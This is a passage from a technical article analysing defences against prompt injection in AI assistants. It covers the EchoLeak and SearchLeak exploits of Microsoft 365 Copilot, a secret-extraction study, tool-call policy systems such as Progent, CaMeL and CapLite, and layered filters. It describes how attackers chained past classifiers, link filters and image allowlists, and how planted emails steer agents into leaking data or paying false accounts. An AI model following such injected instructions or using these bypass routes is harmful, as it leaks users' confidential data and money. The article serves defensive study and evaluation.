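| Injection classifier | A hostile email looks like a command to an AI system | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Removal of outside links and images | The filter recognises every link that the display will show | Markdown has other ways of writing a link, and the filter missed them |
| Allowlist for images | An allowed domain doesn't pass data on | A Microsoft Teams service fetched outside addresses on request |
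| References to sources | Copilot names the email behind its answer | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

The researchers first got past the link filter, but the leak still needed a click. They switched to an image to remove the click, but the allowlist blocked the request. They got around this through SharePoint, which required the employee to accept an invitation, and then through Teams, which required no action from them.

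Multiplying failure rates would overstate the strength of such a chain. If each of three safeguards independently stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. But the researchers could work on one safeguard at a time, and the gaps in the link filter and the allowlist were fixed features of the software, so once the researchers had found a gap, they could rely on it every time.

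The classifier failed much as other input filters have in adaptive tests, and no rule about wording would reliably fix it. The link filter and the allowlist, by contrast, were deterministic checks that applied their rules correctly, but the rules didn't account for how the rest of the system behaved. This is the main caveat to the advice to prefer deterministic safeguards.

#### What Microsoft disclosed and fixed

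The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. In the one-sentence advisory, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft said that AI command injection could let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both classed it as needing no login or user action. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

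Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak in the vulnerability database GCVE uses a broad category for output that can inject commands into another component. Neither that entry nor the advisory specifies which safeguard Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of an option to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Their account is secondary and relies largely on Aim's disclosure.

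Ravia argues that the real fault was a "scope violation", in which text from outside the company directed the model to use data from inside it. On this view, an email from a stranger shouldn't share a context with confidential files. Reddy and Gujral also recommend separating the two. The principle is sound, but an assistant that followed it strictly couldn't compare a supplier's offer with the company's budget. Aim sells a product meant to detect scope violations, and Ravia's article reports no test of that product.

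Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on a major AI application. More than two years earlier, Rehberger had shown OpenAI an image leak that needed no click. Ravia says EchoLeak differs because earlier attacks required users to direct the chatbot to the hostile content themselves, or let the attacker steal only limited data.

### SearchLeak: the right check at the wrong time

Microsoft says that when someone reports a leak, it looks for variants and tries to block the whole class. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes another leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, again through an image and an allowed Microsoft domain.

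This attack began with a link to Microsoft's site that contained a search request for Copilot. When the employee clicked it, Copilot treated the search request as instructions, searched the employee's mail and wrote a reply containing an image. Microsoft's safeguard would have made the image harmless by converting the reply to plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. By then, the browser had already displayed the unfinished reply and sent the request for the image.

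A test that examined only finished replies would have found nothing wrong. The application needs to sanitise the reply before every screen update, as it should for scripts.

The image request went to Bing, whose servers then fetched the attacker's address. Bing was on the allowlist that Ravia had published a year earlier. Microsoft had closed the Teams route but evidently hadn't removed every allowed service that could forward a request. Varonis advises companies to look for such services on their own allowlists. In its advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw and customers don't need to do anything.

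### Filters for secrets and personal data

All of these controls check where data is going. An output filter can also check the data itself, which matters when the attacker is the user and can read the reply directly.

**Exact matching** suits secrets that the developer can list, such as passwords and access keys. The program searches each reply for those strings and blocks any reply that contains one. It should decode percent-encoding first and search link addresses as well as visible text. If the application streams its replies, it must also hold some text back, or the user could read most of a secret before the filter had a complete match. For a secret of *L* characters, a delay of *L* − 1 characters is enough, so a 40-character key requires a delay of 39.

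The filter can leak information through its refusals. If a user gets the model to write a guess at a secret and the application blocks it, the guess was probably right. This doesn't help an attacker find a long random key, but a four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so the application should limit repeated attempts.

**Pattern matching** finds data that has a known format but can't be listed in advance, such as card numbers. A good filter also verifies the checksum where one exists. The last digit of a card number depends on the others, so checking it removes many false alarms, but about 100 of every 1,000 random 16-digit order numbers would still pass. Names and medical details have no fixed format, so patterns miss them.

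A classifier can learn to label personal information from its context. For example, it may label a sentence about a neighbour's operation as health information, even though the sentence contains no name or number. But like the input classifiers, it makes mistakes that an attacker can search for.

All three check only the data, so they can't distinguish between sending the guest list to the restaurant and sending it to a stranger. Companies can avoid part of the problem by labelling documents in advance. For example, Microsoft's data-loss rules can stop Copilot from summarising files with certain labels, so the model has nothing to leak from them. This works only if someone has labelled the files correctly.

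### The Swept AI study

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested an exact-match filter against an attacker that learned from its failed attempts. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, a company that tests AI systems, and one is at the University of Michigan.

In the experiment, a chatbot's system prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database identifier and an escalation code. It also contained five ordinary instructions and a name for the bot. A second program tried to extract the secrets through normal chat messages, without access to the chatbot's internal workings. Both programs ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off so that they wouldn't affect the comparison.

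The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, it kept the five highest-scoring messages and had its model rewrite them. It also analyzed the chatbot's responses and tried unused strategies from a library of more than 40. Ordinary code calculated the score, adding 0.30 for each complete secret in a reply, 0.10 for the bot's name and 0.05 for each sequence of at least seven words copied from the system prompt. The maximum score was 1, and any score above zero counted as a leak.

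| Configuration | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| No defence | By round 9 |
| Input filter: pattern rules and a large-model classifier | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's message | 84 |
| Stated priority of the system prompt over the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Not within 500 |
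| Output filter | Not within 500 |
| All defences together | Not within 500 |

The output filter blocked any reply that contained a substring of the system prompt. The four defences that rely on the chatbot's model to follow instructions failed between rounds 49 and 277. The input filter doesn't rely on the model in this way, but it failed even sooner.

Scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. After 25 rounds, the version with rules before and after the instructions had leaked in 0.4% of attacks, with a worst score of 0.05. By round 277, its worst score was 0.95. A developer who stopped testing after 250 messages would have thought this version nearly secure.

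#### How much the zero means

Deep and colleagues ran the output filter three more times on its own and three times with all the other defences. They recorded no leaks and reported a total of 15,000 attacks. But six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000, so either the total or the description of the runs is wrong.

The discrepancy hardly matters, because more attacks would add little. The filter blocked replies containing text from the system prompt, and the scoring program searched for text from the same prompt. If the filter works as described, it blocks any reply that would earn points before it reaches the scorer. Almost any attacker would therefore have scored zero, so the result confirms only that the code worked.

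A reply that spelled out a secret letter by letter, wrote it in another encoding, or paraphrased the instructions would have passed the filter and scored zero. Deep and colleagues concede this and suggest adding a model that looks for disguised leaks. They note that it would fail like the other model-based defences if users could influence it.

The scoring also affected the attacking program, which kept whichever messages scored highest. A message that produced a disguised secret scored no better than one that produced a refusal, so the search did not favour the kind of attack most likely to beat the filter. It adapted to the other defences but hardly at all to this one, which makes the test much easier than those Nasr and colleagues ran.

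The test without the output filter also weakens the paper's main claim, that output filtering was the only defence that held. With all the other defences combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10. One complete secret would have scored 0.30, so no attack in that run extracted a secret word for word. The paper nevertheless claims in one place that all nine configurations led to complete disclosure. The combination might have failed later, since the others failed abruptly, and one run is too few to judge it.

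Deep and colleagues didn't test the filter on harmless conversations. They don't say how long a matching substring had to be, and a filter that blocked every reply containing a short phrase from the system prompt would block many useful ones. They also didn't test multi-turn conversations or instructions hidden in retrieved text, so the study provides little evidence of how well the filter would protect an email assistant.

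They did test three models without added defences but with the normal safety settings:

| Model | Highest score | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 300 |

All three models leaked every secret. Claude did so more slowly, which Deep and colleagues take as a sign of greater resistance. But each model also powered the attacker in its own test, so Claude may simply have been a less effective or less willing attacker.

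Swept AI has a commercial interest in these conclusions. The abstract recommends keeping sensitive AI systems away from the public until "tools like Swept AI" have verified their defences. This is a reason for caution about the broad claims, though the main problems are visible in the design itself.

The results against prompt-based defences are still convincing, because a complete secret in a reply is a leak regardless of how the researchers came to look for it. They give developers good reason to distrust short tests and not to rely on a rule such as "never reveal the password". The round numbers shouldn't be read as a ranking, since each appears to come from a single run. The study supports only a narrower claim about the output filter, that exact matching stops word-for-word copies of listed secrets even when the attacker has persuaded the model to reveal them.

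Deep and colleagues' best advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt. If a separate program holds the database password and the model can only request a lookup, no message can make the model reveal the password. This doesn't work for the guest list, which the assistant has to read to answer the restaurant, so the application has to control where that data can go.

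## Checking tool calls before they run

A tool call is also an output with a sink. When an assistant calls a payment tool, the bank interprets the recipient and the amount, much as a browser interprets the address of an image. But a tool call is easier to check than a reply, because its arguments are in separate named fields and the application can hold the call until ordinary code has checked them. Detectors such as AlignmentCheck also run at this point, but they rely on a model's judgment, which hostile text can influence.

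### One payment, four checks

Suppose the employee writes, "Pay Rosa's the £240 deposit for Friday." The assistant searches the mailbox for the restaurant's bank details and finds a message from a stranger who poses as the restaurant and gives a false account number. The model proposes this call:

`send_money(recipient="ACCT-7731", amount=240, currency="GBP")`

A type check compares a tool call with the tool's schema, which lists the arguments and their types. The check can confirm that a payment has a recipient and an amount, but not that the user wanted to pay that recipient, so a call with the wrong recipient can still pass. Software that runs a model can restrict its output so that every call fits the schema, but a model that doesn't know the account number still has to put something in that field.

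Limits on allowed values are stricter. The program might accept only amounts up to £500 and only recipients on the company's approved list. The £500 limit makes no difference here, but the list stops the payment unless the stranger is on it. The list also stops the first payment to any new restaurant.

Permission rules determine which tools a task may use and how. Writing a summary doesn't require a payment, so the program can block the payment tool for the whole task when the request is for a summary. Here the employee did ask for a payment, so a narrow rule could allow one payment of exactly £240. That would prevent a second or larger payment, but the rule can't specify the right account because the request doesn't include it.

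The last check examines where each argument came from. The amount came from the employee, while the account number came from an email that anyone could have sent. A rule that accepts recipients only from the employee or the company's address book stops this payment, whatever the email contains. It also stops the payment if the restaurant's real email supplied the number, because both numbers came from the mailbox and the program cannot distinguish the real one.

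### Progent: permissions that can't grow unnoticed

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write permission rules for each task and ordinary code to enforce them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, with conditions on the arguments. Rules that forbid calls take priority, and the code blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message so the agent can continue with the user's task.

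In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to carry out the tasks in a to-do email from Alice. Before the agent reads any mail, the model writes an initial policy that allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name. One of the recent emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. This may lead the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

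Progent distinguishes between these updates by comparing the calls that each policy allows. If A(P) is the set of calls allowed by the old policy and A(P′) the set allowed by the new one, the update is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Here it looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If there is none, the update takes effect immediately. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a preset rule. The restriction to one Slack name is a narrowing, so it takes effect immediately. The Slack tools and the attacker's email rule are both expansions, so the person or rule approving them has to tell the two apart.

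Narrowing a policy can still help an attacker if the earlier policy was too loose. Suppose the initial policy allows one payment of £240 to any recipient, because the request gives no account number. After the assistant reads the stranger's message, the model may restrict the recipient to ACCT-7731. That update needs no approval, so the payment goes through. The guarantee holds, since the initial policy already allowed that payment, but the company loses the money.

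With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of utility. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. The approver accepted every expansion in these tests, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check contributed nothing to the results. They show that GPT-4o wrote good policies. Even without updates, the initial policy reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

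Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a human approver would get few requests. Attack success fell to 0% with manual approval, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would recognise and refuse a malicious address. Three adaptive attacks, including one that told the policy model to allow all tools, raised attack success only marginally. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantees still depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

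### CaMeL: a program written before the mail arrives

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind developed in 2025, fixes the sequence of actions before any outside text reaches the agent. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the deposit, the program might be:

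```
mail = search_emails("Rosa's deposit")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", mail)
send_money(account, 240)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. When it needs information from the mail, it calls a quarantined model that has no access to tools and stores the answer in the variable `account`. The privileged model never processes the email. The stranger's message can't add a second payment or make the assistant forward the inbox, because the program contains no line that does either.

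The message can still change the value of `account`, so a fixed program alone doesn't protect the deposit. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, CaMeL's interpreter runs a policy function that checks these records and allows or refuses the call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email and the address remains marked as untrusted.

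The record of permitted readers matters when the recipient is legitimate but the content is confidential. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system only has permission to send mail, an attacker can still use an injection to send sensitive data in a plausible message. With CaMeL, a policy could let the system send the guest list only to the restaurant.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their tool converts the program into a model of its possible steps and tests this against rules such as

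AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and "tainted" marks a value from an untrusted source. The program above breaks this rule, so the tool would reject it before the assistant opened any email. The tool would also give the privileged model an example of the violation, and the model could use it to write a better program, perhaps one that takes the account number from the address book. Because the tool simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects safe programs.

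CaMeL's records have to follow the data everywhere. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how these records can be lost when one agent pastes a value from a tool into its written instructions to another agent, and proposes passing such values separately to keep their records intact. Information can also leak through a program's behaviour, for example if an attacker can observe whether a step caused an error. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind.

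In its best-known result, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The loss of utility is modest, but keeping it that small requires a model that can reliably write the programs.

### CapLite: no policy from the model

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests whether smaller models, which people increasingly use for agents on their own devices, can write these policies and programs. It covers 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Policies written for Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. These policies also blocked between 25% and 77% of the write calls (calls that change something or send something out) that agents attempted under attack, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%.

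Within the Qwen3 family, attack success with Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. Larger models also followed injections more often without a defence, so the increase doesn't show that they write worse policies, but their policies didn't offset the extra risk. With CaMeL, small models mostly failed in a safer way. Very few attacks succeeded, but the program didn't run in up to 68% of cases, depending on the model.

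CapLite, published in November 2026, therefore gives the model no part in authorisation:

1. Ordinary code sorts tools into reads and writes by the verbs in their names and descriptions, and blocks tools it can't classify. In a write, every argument counts as an authority argument, one that decides whom or what the call affects, unless it is free text, a date or time, or a choice from fixed options.
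2. A planner receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It commits to a list of writes and leaves placeholders for values it doesn't know.
3. A reader looks up information with read-only tools. It can change its searches as it learns more but can't add a write, and it can't fetch a web address that the user didn't state.
4. A binder fills each placeholder by choosing from values found in the tool results. For authority arguments, the choice includes only values that also appear in the request. Another component writes free text, such as the body of an email.
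5. A mediator, which is ordinary code, checks each write just before it runs.

If G(q) is the set of values in the request q and C the set of values the user has confirmed, the mediator requires

a ∈ G(q) ∪ C

for every authority argument a. The match must be exact, so a request that mentions 100 doesn't authorise a payment of 1. In the deposit example, the amount passes but the account number doesn't, and CapLite asks the employee to confirm it.

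The rule checks whether the user stated a value, but not what the user meant it for. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay a named supplier's latest bill, "but no more than £500". If the bill is a structured record for £240, CapLite requires confirmation because 240 isn't in the request. If someone has changed the record to £500, the amount passes the check because 500 is in the request.

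Xu and colleagues compared the designs on AgentDojo, using the same small model for every role in a given run. These are averages over the 15 models, except for the attack counts:

| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | User's task completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 50.2% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
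| CaMeL | 20 | 27.2% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CapLite's result of zero successful attacks is more informative than the same result from a classifier, because it follows from the design. The planner finishes before the agent reads any outside text, so an injection can't add a write, however persuasive it is. Two attacks written against CapLite also failed. One told the reader to fetch the attacker's web address, and the other planted a record that matched the user's description of the intended one. When Xu and colleagues removed the mediator, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they let the planner add writes after reading, 53 did.

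The count excludes 300 runs in which the attacker only tried to get a particular sentence into the agent's answer. CapLite doesn't defend against this kind of attack, and in one example its answer repeated the planted sentence.

#### What 29% utility means

If an assistant completed only 29% of its tasks, an employee would have to check every job and do most of them by hand, and would probably turn the defence off. Some of the failures are due to weak models, since even the undefended agents completed only half of their tasks under attack.

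Much of the gap between CapLite and the undefended agent comes from having to commit to writes before reading anything. The Qwen3.5-9B model completed 93.8% of harmless tasks without a defence and only 27.8% with CapLite, so it can evidently work out what to do if it can read first. CapLite's plans also can't repeat a step for each record or choose a step according to what the agent finds. Xu and colleagues instead attribute most of the gap to the small models' planning. In 43% of CapLite's failures on harmless tasks, the plan contained the wrong writes or missed necessary ones.

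Nobody answered CapLite's confirmation requests in the main tests, so every request counted as a failure. This affected 123 of 1,455 harmless runs. If all of them had succeeded after a click, the completion rate would have risen from 28.1% to

(409 + 123) / 1,455 ≈ 36.6%.

More capable models would probably help more. Under attack, the largest model in the study, with 35 billion parameters, completed 46.2% of tasks with CapLite and 77.9% without it. CaMeL's result with o3 suggests that a strong model can write a good plan in advance much more often, but Xu and colleagues didn't test CapLite with such a model.

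### An adaptive test of defences outside the model

Progent, CaMeL and CapLite are "out-of-band" defences, meaning that they enforce rules outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues argued in June 2026 that researchers had tested such defences mainly on fixed lists of attacks, the same method that had made input filters look strong. They propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and can use four methods:

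- optimising the injected text against the defence
- faking the origin of data
- persuading the user to approve an action
- looking for leaks in the program's behaviour

The tester should record attack success, completed tasks, requests for approval and added cost.

Their own experiment covers only a small part of this protocol. They tested Progent on the first eight user tasks from three AgentDojo environments, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer, and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack was a handwritten injection that presented the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step, so that the policy writer would allow it.

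| Attack success | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adaptive results are harder to interpret because few attacks succeeded with or without it. Successful attacks fell from 13 to 5 in 120 attempts in the Slack environment and rose from 4 to 8 in 216 in the banking environment. The workspace environment, which includes email, provides no evidence about Progent because the undefended agent ignored every injection there.

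Narisetty and colleagues also didn't try the adaptive injection on an undefended agent. They acknowledge that its milder wording may have been less persuasive, in which case the low rate would be little evidence of Progent's effectiveness. The attack didn't change after a failure either, unlike the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran against filters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Progent would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, but they disclose most of these limits.

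The defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and protected runs needed about 15 times as many model calls.

These defences should still hold up better than filters, because rewording an injection doesn't change whether an account number appears in the user's request. An adaptive attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, manipulate a model that writes the rules, or persuade a person to approve an exception.

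### Asking the user

All three designs can refer a doubtful call to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking clearly dangerous actions, then approving low-risk ones automatically, and asking a person only about the rest. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Under this scheme, an agent can open an email without confirmation but needs it to transfer money to a new bank account.

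Asking people to approve too many actions leads to approval fatigue, in which they click "approve" without reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second guard's reviewer may approve a malicious action after hundreds of routine ones, even though that guard appears more cautious. These results come from modelling, not from studies of people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides some evidence from real incidents. User review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the action would do, with some reports involving both.

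Developers can reduce approval requests, but each method has a drawback. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced requests in its coding tool by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is configured correctly, and it doesn't help with a payment, which has to leave the sandbox to be useful. An "always allow" button also saves clicks, but it gives later injections the same permission. Approving a whole plan at once is less tiring than approving every step, but the user may not yet know which account the plan will pay.

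Even an attentive person can make the wrong decision if the approval request is misleading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the person a plain-language summary and letting them edit the action before approving it. If the model writes that summary after processing the stranger's email, the summary may read "Pay Rosa's the £240 deposit", which is what the employee asked for, and the false account number would be the only sign of trouble.

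The application should therefore build the confirmation screen in ordinary code from the arguments the tool will receive. The screen could show: "Pay £240 to ACCT-7731. This account number came from an email and is not in your address book." The employee can then phone the restaurant on a known number. Showing only the account number would be accurate but of little use, since few people remember a restaurant's account number.

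Other remedies aim to keep reviewers alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction, monitoring for careless approvals and removing incentives to approve by default. For a payment, friction could mean typing the last four digits of the account number after checking them with the restaurant. But a reviewer could skip the check and copy the digits from the hostile email. Confirmation is best kept for a few important decisions that the rules can't settle.

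### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to let a company apply the same rules, such as those for payments, to assistants built with different toolkits. According to Forkast, the security company Zenity developed the standard, launched it in May 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it, and then donated it to OWASP. OWASP (2026) announced it as part of its own project on 2 September.

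OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms provide hooks, which are points where separate code can inspect and control what an agent does. A company could attach a payment rule to a hook that runs before each tool call, then reuse the rule on another platform that supports the standard. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification is also abbreviated ACS and has a similar aim, so developers need to check which one a product supports.

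A standard hook runs the rule at the right moment, but somebody still has to write a good rule and give the hook enough information to apply it. Code that receives only the tool's name and arguments can check an account number against an address book, but it can't determine whether the number came from the employee or from an email. Narisetty and colleagues describe this as an open problem for defences added to existing agents, because the model may combine trusted and untrusted text without recording which source it used.

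### Harm within the rules

Rules on tool calls can't stop an attack that needs no forbidden call. For example, an injection could make the assistant report that the restaurant has cancelled Friday's dinner. The employee may then book somewhere else, even though the assistant made no forbidden call. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the agent's text output. CapLite doesn't cover them either.

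The text inside a permitted call can also do damage. CapLite checks the address on an email but not the body, so an injection could add a false statement or confidential information to a reply the employee requested. CaMeL records who may read each piece of data, so it could catch the confidential information but not the false statement. Users often ask for "the next free slot", so CapLite also lets outside text supply dates and times, which an attacker might use to move a meeting to the wrong day.

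Some harmful choices look legitimate. If the employee asks for the best hotel near the office and a planted review steers the assistant to a poor one, the booking is still the kind of action the employee authorised. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests because an attacker who controls the information could also mislead a human reader.

"Deal with my inbox" is harder still, because the employee wants emails to determine what the assistant does. A strict origin rule would make the employee confirm almost every reply, payment and appointment, while a loose one would let strangers choose these actions. Narisetty and colleagues know of no principled way to tell which tasks of this kind a system can secure. Until there is one, an assistant can safely prepare replies and payments from the inbox, but the employee has to check the recipients and amounts before the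 assistant sends anything.

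## How deployed products combine the layers

Companies that sell AI assistants rarely rely on a single defence. An email assistant may have a classifier that screens input before it reaches the model, safety training in the model, and rules in ordinary code that apply after the model responds. Each layer lets some attacks through, so the strength of the combined defence depends on whether the layers let through the same ones.

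### When a second layer multiplies protection

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

If their errors are independent, filter B misses 10% of whatever A missed, and 1% of attacks get through. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and B adds nothing. Real pairs fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share is

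0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9,

so a correlation of 0.5 lets through 5.5% of attacks, more than five times as many as with independent errors.

Two classifiers that scan text for injections probably have strongly correlated errors. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard both build on DeBERTa, and developers train such models largely on published attacks. Both also judge text by its wording. If an injection reads like a routine office note, the wording gives neither much to detect, and a third classifier of the same kind would probably miss it too.

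A classifier and a rule about recipients have much less in common. The classifier's errors depend on how the attacker phrases the email, so an attacker may be able to reword it until it passes. The rule checks whether the recipient's address is on a list of allowed addresses, which rewording the email doesn't change.

The multiplication still describes an average over many attacks. As EchoLeak showed, an attacker who finds a gap in a deterministic check can exploit it every time, and then only the other layers offer protection.

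False alarms also accumulate across layers. If four layers each interrupt 1% of harmless tasks and their errors are independent, together they interrupt 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Layers whose errors overlap interrupt fewer harmless tasks but also stop fewer attacks.

### Microsoft's stack

Microsoft combines probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, with deterministic ones. It prefers deterministic checks because they give guarantees, but it regards reliably detecting injections as an open research problem.

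Prompt Shields is an input classifier that Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. When it flags a text, the application has to block the text or respond in some other way. The alerts can also go to the customer's security staff, who can compare them with other incidents.

Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. There are three modes, shown here for a harmless line in the restaurant's email:

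| Mode | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<Table for 12>>` |
| Datamarking | `Tableˆforˆ12` |
| Encoding | `VGFibGUgZm9yIDEy` |

In delimiting mode, the marks should be random. If an attacker knew the closing mark, an email could include it and make the rest of its text appear to come from outside the document. Datamarking repeats its mark throughout the text, so it doesn't depend on one boundary. The encoding in the last row is base64, which capable models can decode but looks nothing like an employee's request. It also makes the text about a third longer, and a model that decodes it badly will write a worse summary. Microsoft acknowledges that the modes differ in ease of use, protection and effect on the task.

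Spotlighting's encoding is very different from output encoding. An HTML encoder prepares text for a browser, whose fixed rules treat the encoded characters as data. Spotlighting encodes text for a language model, which has to decode the email to summarise it and can still follow an instruction in it. Nasr and colleagues broke spotlighting in more than 95% of cases with adaptive attacks. Encoding the input also doesn't protect the browser, so the application still has to encode or sanitise the summary before displaying it. The application should run the classifier on the original email, because a classifier trained on ordinary language may miss an attack encoded in base64.

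Microsoft designs its deterministic controls on the assumption that some injections will succeed. The company compares them to the protections in ordinary software that stop attackers from exploiting memory bugs. Access controls limit which data Copilot can draw on, and other controls block known ways of leaking data, such as images and certain untrusted links.

Where these controls aren't enough, Microsoft relies on user consent. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. An injection can still change the draft, and the user may send it without noticing.

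Microsoft gives no attack success rates for this stack. Its research projects include TaskTracker, a detector that examines the model's internal activations instead of the text. It might make different mistakes from Prompt Shields, in which case the two would complement each other better than two text classifiers would.

### Anthropic's figures with and without safeguards

Anthropic trains its Claude models to resist injection and, in many of its products, runs probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Some products also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. A developer who builds an email assistant on the bare model shouldn't assume that it includes the probes or the classifier.

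Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, compares attack success with and without these added safeguards, which are probes in the coding and computer-use tests and auto mode in the browser test. The figures below are for models that reason at length before they answer.

| Test and attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios breached, without → with safeguards |
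|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |

The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an attack program from the security-testing company Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. For the coding test, Shade had learned from attacking earlier models before Anthropic ran it against the new ones, so it never adapted to Opus 5 with probes. Anthropic built the browser test itself, using attacks by professional testers.

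In coding, attacks succeeded about a third as often with probes as without them, so the probes apparently missed roughly one in three of the attacks that the model would have followed. In computer use, where the model operates a graphical screen, they missed nearly half.

A low overall success rate can hide a serious weakness. In the computer-use test, the attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), but all 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%. Probes roughly halved the number of successes to seven, again all in one scenario, but an attacker with 200 tries at that scenario would get through with or without them.

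The zero in the browser test is impressive but doesn't prove that auto mode stops every attack. If 2.3% of such scenarios were open to attack, a test of 129 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. Anthropic writes that the two parts of auto mode "fail independently", because the probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions. That is a good reason to expect them to miss fewer of the same attacks than two input filters would. But the test measured only the combination, so it can't show how independent the parts are. The comparison also leaves out the common set-up in which the probes run but auto mode is off. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for this test, always runs the probes.

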